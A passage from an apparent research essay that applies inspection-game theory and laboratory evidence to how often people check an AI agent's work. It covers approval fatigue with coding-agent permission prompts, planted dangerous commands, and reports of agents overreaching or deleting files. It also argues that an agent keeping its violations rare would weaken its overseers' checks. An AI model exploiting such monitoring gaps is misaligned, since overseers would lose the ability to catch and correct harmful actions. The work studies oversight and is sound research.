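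Poulsen and Roos found only weak evidence that physical timing matters, which gives some support to treating a finished but unread action as if both sides had moved at once. Huck and Müller had suspected that timing matters more. They speculated that merely going first might help to select the equilibrium that the first mover prefers, even when the second mover sees the first move imperfectly. Their experiment could not separate this effect from second movers' habit of believing the report of the first move, because the report and the order of moves always came together.

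### From using information to buying it

These experiments show fairly clearly that people use information about a move that has already been made even when they would ignore it in a pure equilibrium, and that they are slow to give it up when doing so would earn them more. In Huck and Müller's data, using the information was mostly good judgement, because the leaders were less predictable than they would be in the equilibrium.

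But people who use a free report may not be willing to pay for one. A follower who believes every report might still refuse to spend 0.20 marks on one, while another might pay far more than the 0.37 it was worth. Of these four studies, only Morgan and Várdy's charged people to look. Its results at low and high costs suggest that fewer people looked when looking was expensive, or at least that too few did to preserve the leaders' advantage. The same difference could arise if people overvalue information but stop buying it once the price passes a personal limit. If those limits varied, average looking would decline gradually as the price rose, even if nobody chose in the way that quantal response equilibrium describes.

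## Do inspectors in the laboratory respond to the cost of inspecting?

The inspection game is a clearer test of the fully rational model than the experiments in which followers pay to see a leader's move, because it has only one equilibrium, in which the inspector checks at the same rate at every cost below D. If inspectors in a laboratory check less as checks become more expensive, the model is wrong about them.

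### When inspecting pays better

*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tests this most directly, by changing the inspectors' own incentives. The 200 participants were either citizens, who could steal money from each other, or inspectors, who could pay to detect the thieves. In equilibrium, stronger incentives to inspect should reduce theft and leave the inspection rate unchanged. Theft did fall, but inspectors also inspected more often.

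A stronger incentive to inspect could mean a bigger reward for catching a thief or a lower inspection cost. Fully rational players would respond to the two in the same way, because the equilibrium theft rate depends only on the ratio of cost to reward. Noisy players respond to them in nearly the same way. In the running example with λ = 1, halving the cost of a check from 4 to 2 raises the developer's check rate from 40% to 56%, and doubling the harm from 10 to 20 raises it to 57%. So whichever incentive changed, Rauhut's result supports the claim that people check less as checking becomes more expensive, at least when they play both roles.

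### The same effect in matching pennies

Own-payoff effects are easiest to see in matching pennies. Goeree and Holt, in their 2001 paper *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had pairs of people play a version of it once for money. A match normally paid the matcher 80 cents and a mismatch 40, and the opponent got the reverse. Goeree and Holt then changed a single number, the matcher's payoff for a match on heads:

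| Matcher's payoff for a match on heads | Matchers choosing heads | Nash prediction | Opponents choosing heads | Nash prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 48% | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| 320 cents | 96% | 50% | 16% | 12.5% |
| 44 cents | 8% | 50% | 80% | 91% |

Depending on the payoff, almost all matchers chose one option or almost all chose the other, while their opponents stayed fairly close to the predicted rates. Ochs (1995) and McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) had people play similar games over many rounds. Players again favoured the option whose payoff had gone up, but much less strongly.

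The overseer in an inspection game is also a matcher: she wants to check when the agent has violated and to accept its work unread when it has complied. A lower inspection cost c raises her payoff from checking whether or not the agent has violated, so these results suggest that she would check more if c fell and less if it rose.

How often she checks may also depend on whether she plays once or repeatedly. Neither side can learn how the other is behaving in a single round, but over many rounds a strategic agent would react to any change in how often she checks, and its reaction would offset part of that change. Her response to a new reviewing tool could therefore be larger in the first week than after several months.

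### Heavier penalties at a constant inspection cost

Other experimenters have varied the penalty instead of the cost of inspecting, to test the penalty paradox. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) introduced a laboratory design for this, and Rauhut (2015) describes that study as confirming that heavier penalties reduce inspections rather than crime. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) found that heavier penalties reduce both.

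Rauhut and Junker's 196 participants in Leipzig first earned some money in a quiz. In each of 30 rounds, the computer formed new groups of two citizens, who could steal from each other, and two inspectors, each responsible for one citizen. A theft earned the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. Inspecting cost 5 points and earned the inspector 10 if it uncovered a theft. A thief who was caught paid 6 points under the light penalty and 25 under the heavy one.

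In the developer's terms, c = 5, D = 10 and g = 5. After subtracting the 5 points gained from the theft, f is 1 under the light penalty and 20 under the heavy one. About half the participants faced the light penalty for 15 rounds and then the heavy one, and the rest faced them in the opposite order. The ranges below cover the middle half of the 15 rounds in each condition:

| Condition | Thefts | Nash prediction | Inspections | Nash prediction |
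|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light penalty, played first | 54–66% | 50% | 48–56% | 83% |
| Heavy penalty, played second | 33–46% | 50% | 31–40% | 20% |
| Heavy penalty, played first | 44–52% | 50% | 42–56% | 20% |
| Light penalty, played second | 64–72% | 50% | 54–64% | 83% |

Going by the midpoints of these ranges, the heavier penalty cut inspections by 17 percentage points in one group and 10 in the other, although theory predicted a cut of 63. It also cut thefts by about 20 points in both groups, where theory predicted no change.

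The cost of inspecting was always 5 points, so the experiment can't show directly how inspectors respond to it. It does show that they responded to how much an inspection was worth. At these payoffs, inspecting is profitable when more than half of citizens steal. Under the light penalty, more than half stole, and inspectors mostly inspected more than half the time. When the heavy penalty came second, the rates of stealing and inspection both fell well below half. When it came first, both rates were too close to half to tell whether they were above or below it. Quantal response equilibrium requires this pattern if each player usually picks the better option.

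After every round, the inspectors learned what their citizen had done, whether or not they had inspected. A developer who accepts a change unread may never find out whether it was bad, so she would have a harder time than the inspectors did noticing that violations had become more common.

Rauhut and Junker then simulated two kinds of noisy player to see which would reproduce these rates. In one simulation, players misjudge how often the other side steals or inspects, but respond perfectly to that estimate. In the other, the noise is in their decisions instead. Without noise, both simulations produce cycles whose average is close to the Nash rates, even though the players rely only on their own experience and don't know each other's payoffs. So a developer could arrive at a flat check rate, on average, by reacting to what she has seen, without reasoning about what keeps the agent indifferent.

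The misjudging players offer another route to a falling check curve. At the extreme, an overseer has no idea how often the agent violates, and her guess is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. She checks whenever the guess is above c/D, so her check rate is

p = 1 − c/D

With D = 10, the inspector checks 90% of the time at c = 1, 60% at c = 4 and 20% at c = 8. She always chooses the best action given her beliefs, but those beliefs contain no information about the agent, so only her own payoffs affect how often she checks. In further simulations that varied the cost of inspecting, both kinds of noise made inspection rates depend more on the inspector's own payoffs.

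When noise carried about half the weight in the decision, the simulation reproduced the combinations of theft and inspection that Rauhut and Junker observed, which no amount of misjudgement did. This doesn't establish the logit formula, because the simulation used uniform noise, which can give different rates than the formula does.

### Did people's precision stay the same?

Quantal response equilibrium can predict how far checking falls only if a precision estimated from one set of payoffs also works for another. Rauhut and Junker's rates allow a rough test. If everyone chose by the logit formula with a precision of λ = 0.2 per point, 59% of citizens would steal and 54% of inspectors would inspect under the light penalty, which is close to what happened. Under the heavy penalty, the theft rate would fall to 28%. The midpoints of the observed ranges were 40% and 48%, so the heavy penalty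 deterred people much less than a constant λ implies.

We can also calculate the λ that would explain each midpoint. For the citizens who faced the light penalty first, λ is about 0.22 under the light penalty and 0.11 under the heavy one. For those who faced the heavy penalty first, it is about 0.52 under the light penalty and 0.01 under the heavy one. The second group's choices under the heavy penalty were therefore close to coin tosses, although each theft lost them about 7 points on average.

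The same calculation for inspectors gives values from 0.08 to 0.57, but these are much less reliable. Inspectors gained or lost only a point or two on average by inspecting, so a small error in the observed rates would change the values a lot.

Precision therefore doesn't seem to have stayed the same when the penalty changed, at least for the citizens. Rauhut and Junker's measure of noise looks steadier, at about half in every condition, but their simulation of noisy decisions divides payoffs by the largest possible result. If they did this separately for each penalty, each point counted for less when the penalty was heavy, which has the same effect as lowering λ. Someone who estimated a developer's λ from minor bugs could likewise be wrong about how she would respond when a bad change might destroy a database.

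### Fines and bonuses

A penalty can also change what a check is worth to the inspector. In *Encouraging compliance* (2014), Nosenzo, Offerman, Sefton and van der Veen compared fines for violating with bonuses for complying. Standard theory predicts that in their version of the inspection game, fines deter violations but bonuses encourage them.

The odd prediction about bonuses makes sense if the inspector collects the fines and pays the bonuses. Suppose the developer in the running example collects the agent's penalty of f = 3 whenever she catches a violation, and each check costs her 1. The agent then violates 7.7% of the time, and she checks 25% of its changes. If she must also pay the agent a bonus of 1 whenever a check finds good work, such a check costs her 2 in total. The violation rate then has to rise to 14.3% before checking is worthwhile for her, and the agent is indifferent between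 violating and complying when she checks only 20% of its changes.

Fines were effective in the experiment. Rauhut and Junker's study found the same, and there the result was evidence against the fully rational model because the inspectors' reward stayed fixed. Here the fully rational model also predicts that fines will be effective, so the result does little to distinguish that model from quantal response equilibrium.

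### An inspection cost that varied from 0.1 to 0.9

Dorris and Glimcher (2004), in *Activity in Posterior Parietal Cortex is Correlated with the Relative Subjective Desirability*, varied the cost of inspecting over almost its whole range. They were neuroscientists who wanted to know how the brain represents the value of an action, and they used a game between a worker and an employer. The worker's payoff comes first in each cell, and c is the cost of inspecting:

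| | Employer doesn't inspect | Employer inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Worker works | 0.5, 2 | 0.5, 2 − c |
| Worker shirks | 1, 0 | 0, 1 − c |

An inspection that catches a shirker saves the employer 1, so D = 1. A worker who shirks gains 0.5 if the employer doesn't inspect and loses 0.5 if the employer does. The employer should therefore inspect 50% of the time at every cost, and the worker should shirk with probability c. The costs were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with 150 rounds at each in random order. Participants didn't see the payoffs and had to learn by trial and error.

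Most of the data are about workers. Five people played the worker against human employers, and eight played against a computer that learned from their past choices and inspected whenever inspecting had the higher expected payoff. Two monkeys also played against the computer for water, choosing between two targets by moving their eyes.

Shirking rose with the cost of inspecting in all three groups, as both models predict. But the people and monkeys who faced the computer shirked more often than predicted at costs of 0.1 and 0.3, and the monkeys shirked less often than predicted at 0.7 and 0.9. Quantal response equilibrium predicts this kind of shift towards 50%. With λ = 5, for example, workers would shirk 27% of the time at a cost of 0.1 and 73% at 0.9, while employers' inspection rate would fall from 70% to 30%.

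Dorris and Glimcher suggest another reason for the extra shirking at low inspection costs. A worker who works earns the same whether or not the employer inspects, so he can learn how often inspections happen only by shirking. The same motive would make a developer check more than the immediate benefit justifies, since reading changes is often her only way to learn what the agent is doing.

For employers, the paper shows data from only one human pair, who played at inspection costs of 0.5, 0.9 and then 0.3. The employer inspected close to half the time at 0.5 and 0.3, which is the closest any of these results comes to supporting the Nash prediction that the inspection rate stays the same at every cost. At 0.9, the worker shirked less than the predicted 90% of the time, which made inspecting unprofitable, and the employer inspected less. Noisy players would inspect less at higher costs for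 the same reason, but this is only one pair.

When people played people, the workers' earnings suggest that employers' inspection rates varied with the cost of inspecting. Dorris and Glimcher calculated the average payoff from shirking as a share of the combined payoffs from shirking and working, and found that it differed significantly across inspection costs. Working always paid 0.5, and shirking paid 1 unless the employer inspected, so the share could change only if employers inspected shirkers at a different rate. This test doesn't show whether inspections fell steadily as the cost rose.

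In the games against the computer, the computer inspected the person, which is the reverse of a person overseeing an AI agent. A later study, *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, used a similar arrangement. Participants always played the worker against a computer, but believed that the employer was a person in another room. Such experiments can show how people respond to being checked by a machine, but they don't measure how often people would pay to check one.

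### Team leaders who could pay for monitoring

The inspectors discussed so far decided case by case. In *Limiting the Leader* (Boosey, Isaac and Ramalingam, 2021), a team leader could commit to monitoring before anyone else acted, which is closer to an overseer who announces her policy in advance.

Each team had four members, who decided over 20 rounds how much of an endowment to invest in a joint project that multiplied their investments. By default, the members shared the revenue equally, which gave each of them a reason to invest nothing and profit from the others' investments. If the multiplier were 2, for instance, a member who invested one point would add two points to the revenue but get back only half a point. Under monitoring, the members shared the revenue in proportion to what each had invested, so the same member would get back the full two points.

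Before each round's investments, the leader announced whether they would monitor and how much of the revenue they would take before the others got their shares. Monitoring was free in one treatment and cost 20 points in another. Boosey and colleagues show that if monitoring isn't too expensive, the game has many equilibria in which the leader monitors and everyone invests everything. These equilibria differ in how much the other members will let the leader take first. A cost of 20 points should not, by itself, have deterred leaders from monitoring.

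Many leaders rarely monitored when monitoring cost 20. This was the main reason why fewer than a quarter of teams in that treatment raised investment towards the efficient level, compared with just under half when monitoring was free. The successful leaders in the free treatment monitored almost all the time and kept their claims modest. Across the teams, average investment was significantly higher with monitoring than without it.

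This is evidence that even overseers who can commit check less as checking becomes more expensive, but cost may not explain the whole drop in monitoring. A leader who pays 20 for monitoring has to claim at least 20 to get the money back directly, and when leaders claimed more than seemed fair, the other members' investment collapsed. Some leaders may therefore have gone without monitoring to avoid looking greedy, in which case part of the drop reflects how they expected the team to react and not how they weighed the cost.

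In a third treatment, teams had no leader, and monitoring took effect automatically whenever the revenue covered its cost of 20. Investment rose quickly towards the maximum. Monitoring cost the same as in the treatment where leaders often failed, but nobody could decide to skip it or claim more than it cost. Boosey and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the leaders' power to make claims, though their design changed both the claims and the choice to skip monitoring at once.

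## How do people check the work of AI systems?

The thieves and shirkers in the inspection games could respond to how often people checked them. In most experiments on checking AI, the AI can't respond, because the experimenters decide beforehand how often it will be wrong. The person overseeing it therefore faces the same decision as the developer in the original problem. She should check when the expected harm from accepting the AI's work unread, qD, is greater than the cost of a check, c.

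Even a fully rational overseer of such an AI stops checking once c is high enough. A drop in checking is therefore not evidence against full rationality here, although it is in the inspection game. Even a gradual decline is consistent with full rationality if people's costs differ. Suppose that 100 fully rational developers all face q = 20% and D = 10, so a check is worth 2 to each of them, but their costs of reading a change are spread evenly from 50% below the average to 50% above it. When the average cost is 1, all 100 read the change. When it is 2, 50 of them do, at 3 about 17 do, and at 4 nobody does.

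### Making an answer harder to check

The most direct evidence on the effort of checking an AI comes from a study that used mazes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) showed people a maze with four possible exits and an AI's suggestion of which one was right. The simulated AI was right 80% of the time, so q was 20%. The mazes were grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares, and larger mazes took more effort to solve.

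Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so these participants could check the answer by following the route instead of solving the maze themselves.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, those who saw only the suggested exit accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions in the medium mazes than in the small ones. Highlighting the route made no clear difference in the small or medium mazes, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help in the medium ones. In the largest mazes, where the highlighted route saved the most effort, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

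Later experiments in the series changed the explanation instead of the maze. Some participants got written directions, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace onto the maze. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions, and the effect was larger when the explanations were easier to check. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more, as the rule predicts for a larger D.

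People sometimes accept a wrong suggestion after trying to check it, so the share of wrong suggestions they accept can differ from the share they don't check. Someone who tried to solve a 50 × 50 maze, got lost and accepted the AI's exit still counted as relying on the AI. Larger mazes probably caused more of these failed attempts, so part of the effect of maze size may come from worse checks rather than fewer checks. This explanation fits the effect of higher pay less well, because the mazes stayed the same.

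Outside the experiment on pay, most participants received a flat $4, so a wrong exit cost them no money. In money terms, D was zero and nobody should have checked anything. Those who did check presumably cared about getting the answer right, but we don't know how much. The experiments therefore show whether people check more or less as c rises, but not whether they stop checking at the value of c given by the rule.

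### Checking less when the AI is confident

A check also becomes less worthwhile when the AI is less likely to be wrong, even if checking is no harder. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) measured how people's effort changes with the AI's confidence. In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true or false. With each statement, they saw an estimate of the probability that it was true from an AI fact-checker built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The probabilities were calibrated, so about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely were in fact true.

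Participants could look things up before answering. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of their own probability estimates. If we count only the 35 cents, a perfect check is worth most when the AI's probability is 50%. Someone who followed the AI would then be wrong half the time, so the check is worth 17.5 cents. It is worth 3.5 cents when the probability is 90% and nothing when it is 100%.

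Participants spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement. They spent about 40% less time when the AI rated a statement as certainly true than when it gave a 50% probability that the statement was true. They reported using outside sources for 64% of statements, and used them less often when the AI's rating was more confident.

When the AI's probability was 50%, participants' checks were right 62% of the time. Checking therefore earned them about 4 cents more than a coin toss would have, compared with 17.5 cents more if their checks had always been right. When the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had copied its answer.

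Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own information, not to distrust of the AI. An overseer with this overconfidence will overestimate what a check is worth. She may therefore keep checking when the cost would lead a better-informed overseer to stop, and she may also overrule good work.

This experiment measured how much effort people put into checking, which the earlier theory treats differently from whether they check at all. Participants also learned the right answer after every statement, unlike a developer who accepts a change without reading it.

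To respond to q, people need some way of estimating it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants made decisions with the help of answers from a language model, which they could verify by clicking links or searching the web. When they weren't shown the model's uncertainty, they did not verify wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. When they saw how uncertain the model was about its answer as a whole, they said they had searched the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. When they saw its uncertainty about individual relations within the answer, they clicked links for 20% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones. Showing uncertainty for each token, a word or part of a word, made no significant difference.

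People also say they consider the stakes. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people how they deal with a language model's false statements. A quarter said they decide whether to verify an answer based on what would happen if it were wrong, and another 11% said they didn't verify answers at all. These answers are self-reported, and people may check less often than they say.

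### Paying people to think for themselves

Changing the payoffs can greatly affect whether people accept an AI's answer without thinking about it. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people up to 30 distorted photographs to classify in five minutes. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence for each photograph. They could accept the answer, or press a button to classify the photograph themselves by choosing from 16 categories.

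Solving an image is a more demanding kind of check than reading a change, because it means doing the task again. Holstein and colleagues derive the condition under which someone should solve it:

(P_H − P_AI)(γ + β) > λ

P_H and P_AI are the probabilities that the person and the AI answer correctly, γ is the reward for a correct answer, β is the penalty for a wrong one, and λ is the cost of the effort. If the person is always right, P_H − P_AI is the AI's error rate, and the condition becomes the rule qD > c, with γ + β as the harm.

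One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer, however they reached it. A second group earned 3 pence for correctly accepting the AI's answer and 6 pence for a correct answer of their own. A third group earned 3 pence for any correct answer, plus 6 pence if they solved the image themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
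| AI's answer accepted without an attempt | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| "Solved", but with the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Even without a bonus, people were much more likely to accept the AI's answer where it was better than they were. Bonuses sharply reduced acceptance. In the third group, people accepted 45% of the AI's answers without attempting their own when no bonus was available, and 10% when one was.

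However, some participants only appeared to make this extra effort. Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of being right about an image. In the second group, accepting its answer earned 2.7 pence on average, while pressing the button and entering the same answer earned 5.4, even without looking at the image again. Some participants described doing something like this, and the group with a bonus on every image got through the most images even though it accepted so few answers outright. Not every matching answer was copied, since people who really solved an image often agreed with the AI.

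The changes in accuracy were small, and the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. Holstein and colleagues report differences of about 0.1 standard deviations between groups of 60 people. Their weighted analysis gives t-statistics of 5 or 6, but a simple comparison of groups that size would give about 0.5, which is far from significant. The effect on acceptance is more than ten times as large and would be clear under either method.

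Some of the difference between the groups may not be due to the effort of checking, because the groups with bonuses also earned less for accepting a correct answer. But the experiment shows that recorded checks can become more common without people checking much more. Similarly, a developer paid for each review she opens could open more reviews without doing much more checking.

### What users of coding agents approve

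Outside the laboratory, the best-documented check on an AI agent is the permission prompt. Before running a command or changing a file, the agent stops and shows the user the proposed action. The user sees the request without effort, but needs time and attention to work out what the action would do.

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Both posts introduce an automated replacement for the prompts, so Anthropic has a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of human review.

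A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people approve requests without reading them. If 3% of requests were bad, a developer who read every one carefully would approve 97%. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task. Plans take longer to read than most commands, but they are probably more likely to contain something the user doesn't want, and rejecting a bad plan can save a lot of work. People may therefore read plans closely because qD is larger for plans.

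Other evidence does point to a lack of checking. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off. Either choice sets p to zero for a whole class of actions before the user knows what they will be.

People seem to stop checking an agent's actions partly because they get so many approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode", when the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. At five seconds each, 300 prompts would take 25 minutes to read. The sample contains only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how often automatic approval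 leads to trouble.

In another 31 reports, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt itself was uninformative. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script contains. A useful check would mean opening the file, which takes much more effort than the length of the prompt suggests.

People who get fewer prompts don't necessarily read each one more carefully. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested agents that attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of participants had to decide on every action. Another group wrote rules in advance that allowed some actions, blocked others and sent the rest to the user, which cut the average number of prompts to 10.9.

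The participants who decided on every action approved 40% of the overreaching ones. Those who had written rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them. Their rules had already blocked some actions, perhaps the most obviously bad ones, which would make the rest harder to judge. But even counting these automatic blocks, the group with rules stopped only 40% of overreaching actions, compared with 60% in the group without them. The total time people spent intervening didn't reliably fall either.

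The burden of checking may also lead people to approve things they don't understand. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, proposes this as a hypothesis to test. It also suggests that developers who watch an agent's output, ready to interrupt, read its approval requests less closely. Only 20% of the developers in the study logged or audited what their agents did.

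Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a news report on a study by Anthropic, says that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to be watching for signs of trouble instead of checking every step.

People also correct an agent's work after it has finished. *SWE-chat* (2026), which collected coding sessions from real users, found that users interrupted the agent in about 3.5–5.2% of turns but pushed back on its work after roughly 46% of their prompts. They pushed back about as often when the agent wrote all the code as when they shared the work. So users who approve nearly every command can still correct the agent often.

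Running a program to see whether it works often takes less effort than reading each of the agent's steps, but it finds only the faults that show when the program runs. A program with a security vulnerability may run normally, and in the same data, code written entirely by agents introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of code written by humans alone. Checking afterward is also too late if the agent has deleted something the developer can't restore.

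None of these usage data come from experiments that varied the effort a prompt required. The data suggest that people avoid frequent, tedious checks and keep some that are easier or more valuable, but can't show how often people check at each level of effort. The same is true of Duma and colleagues' data on agents' pull requests.

### When dangerous actions are rare

In the maze experiment, one suggestion in five was wrong, but most of a coding agent's requests are harmless. People might miss a dangerous request partly because they have seen so few.

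Anthropic tested whether people would block a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid testers in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, a research vendor replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about which commands they approved. Only 143 of them (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

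The low overall rate might reflect a sensible choice not to read. If reading a prompt takes five seconds and one command in 1,000 is dangerous, reading every prompt is worthwhile only if a dangerous command does harm equivalent to more than 5,000 seconds of lost time, or about 83 minutes. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, the threshold is almost 14 hours. Losing a production database could easily do a company more harm than that. But the testers were working on somebody else's test project, where a bad command could do them very little harm.

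The fall over the session could have a similar explanation. Suppose a tester starts out expecting one command in ten to be dangerous, and is about as confident in that estimate as if she had based it on ten earlier commands. After 50 harmless commands, she would expect only one in 60 to be dangerous. At first, a five-second read is worthwhile if a dangerous command would lose her at least 50 seconds, but that threshold has now risen to 300 seconds, so she might reasonably read the first prompts and skip the later ones. This reasoning requires her to know that the 50 commands were harmless, but if she approved them unread, she knows only that nothing visibly went wrong.

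She might also be tired, which raises c. The testers who saw 50 prompts may also have differed from those who saw the dangerous command early, for instance because people who click quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the position of the planted command, so we can't attribute the fall from 17% to 5% to fatigue alone.

People may also miss dangerous commands that they do check. Someone who reads a command still has to judge whether it is dangerous, and she may need stronger evidence when danger is rare. Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the prevalence effect, and they have studied it in tasks such as searching X-ray images of luggage for weapons. The checking rule leaves this effect out because it assumes that a check always reveals whether an action is good, so a low q can affect only the decision to check.

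A standard model of detection shows how large this effect could be. In the model, the developer gives each command a score for how dangerous it seems. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for safe commands and 2 for dangerous ones. If blocking a safe command is as bad as approving a dangerous one, she does best to block a command only when its score makes it more likely to be dangerous than safe.

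| Dangerous commands | Score needed to block | Dangerous commands caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% |

She reads every command with the same care in all three rows, but someone who counted only the dangerous commands she blocked would conclude that her check rate had fallen sharply.

Higher stakes should offset this. If 1% of commands are dangerous, and approving one of them does 100 times as much harm as blocking a safe command, a developer should block any command that scores above about 1. She would again catch 84% of the dangerous ones. An overseer who missed most rare dangers even with a lot to lose would therefore be making a mistake, unless she learned much less from reading the commands than the developer does in this example.

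The two experiments on approval fit the idea that people miss more when faults are rare. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 39% of the actions overreached, and participants who had to decide on every action blocked 60% of these. Anthropic's testers met one planted command among dozens of prompts and blocked it in 14% of cases. But the participants, tasks and bad actions differed, so rarity may explain only a small part of the gap. A proper test would vary only how often dangerous commands appeared. It would also need to record whether people had opened or read each request, to separate those who didn't look from those who looked and saw nothing wrong.

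In the inspection game, an agent gains from a violation on average unless its penalty f is at least (1 − p)/p times its gain g, where p is now the probability that it gets caught. The reason a violation goes uncaught doesn't affect this threshold. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the penalty would have to be more than six times the gain, and at 5%, 19 times. An agent that could keep its violations rare would benefit in two ways, because people would have less reason to look and would be slower to believe what they saw.

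### An AI that responds to checks

The experimenters planted the commands, so the commands would have appeared however carefully the testers read. Most of the real incidents that Anthropic describes weren't strategic either. In one, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches of a project. Anthropic attributes such incidents to models taking more initiative than the user intended. Such misunderstandings wouldn't become more common if a user stopped reading prompts, unless later training rewarded the agent for whatever users had approved.

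People who know about misconduct by an AI agent seem willing to pay to stop it. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026) used a task in which someone reports die rolls and can raise profits by misreporting them, at a possible cost to a charity. Human principals told either a human or an AI agent how far to put profit ahead of accuracy. In a separate study, 300 observers could pay to flag a principal's instruction. Flagging cancelled the principal's gain and gave the money to the charity.

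Observers were more likely to flag worse instructions, and whether the agent was a human or an AI made no difference. They flagged more often when principals delegated to an AI, but only because principals then made more unethical requests. After accounting for how the agents behaved, the extra flags fully cancelled the additional harm from delegating to AI.

The observers could already see the instruction, so they paid to act on what they saw, whereas c is the cost of checking. In the developer's game, rejecting a violation costs nothing once she has found it. If she also had to report it, argue with a colleague or redo the work, a check would be worth less to her and she would check less often. The results of Purcell and colleagues suggest that this added cost wouldn't stop everyone from acting. However, those results concern misconduct that a human had asked for, and they don't show how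 an agent adapts to being watched.

None of these experiments paid people to inspect a strategic AI agent while varying the cost of inspection, and there may be no such experiment yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how much effort checking took, but their AI was wrong 20% of the time regardless of what people did. In Rauhut's experiment, thieves and inspectors responded to one another, but all of them were human. Applying either result to a person overseeing a strategic AI agent assumes that adding the feature the experiment lacked wouldn't change the result, but in the noisy model it would.

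The missing experiment could use a simple learning program instead of an advanced AI. An experimenter could reverse the roles in Dorris and Glimcher's games against a computer, so that one group of people would pay to inspect a program that learned when it could shirk without being caught. A second group would inspect a program that shirked equally often at the start but never adapted. The experimenter would vary the price of each inspection. If the agent's reaction matters as much as the noisy model predicts, the second group's checking should fall more steeply as the price rises.

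## Is quantal response the right explanation?

If people check a strategic agent less as checks become more expensive, the simplest fully rational model is wrong, but quantal response equilibrium (QRE) isn't necessarily right. Critics doubt that QRE rules out enough possible results for a good fit to be strong evidence for it, and several other theories can also explain a falling check rate.

### How much does the model rule out?

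Researchers usually test QRE by choosing the precision λ that best matches people's choices and then judging how close the match is. Haile and colleagues show that a close match can be very weak evidence for QRE. QRE can reproduce any behaviour in which every option has some chance of being chosen, even if each option's disturbance must be independent of the others. The same is true if the disturbances can be related but must all have the same distribution. QRE rules out some behaviour only under stronger assumptions, such as imposing both conditions at once.

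*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) gives an example that carries over easily to the developer. Suppose checking leaves her 1 worse off on average than accepting unread. Accepting has no disturbance, and checking has a disturbance of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. She then checks 90% of the time, although checking is the worse option on average. Other disturbances would produce any other check rate.

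Their remedy, regular QRE, puts four conditions directly on people's choices. Every option has some chance of being chosen, these chances change smoothly with payoffs, people choose an option more often when its payoff rises, and they choose better options more often than worse ones. In one version of matching pennies, these conditions allow only 16.7% of the possible combinations of the two players' choice rates.

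The inspection game gives a similar figure, 15% of all combinations of check rate and violation rate. With D = 10, g = 1, f = 3 and c = 4, regular QRE allows a check rate of 25–50% if the violation rate is below 40%, or a check rate above 50% if the violation rate is between 40% and 50%. But any combination inside that area fits the logit formula perfectly if the developer and the agent can each have their own λ. Allowing separate λs is common in practice. According to Haile and colleagues, McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber proposed them after finding that a single λ didn't fit their matching-pennies data.

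Comparing check rates at several costs is a more demanding test, but it works only if λ is the same at each cost. If λ were 10 when c = 1 and 1 when c = 4, QRE would predict that the check rate rises from 31% to 40% despite the higher cost.

### Does precision carry over?

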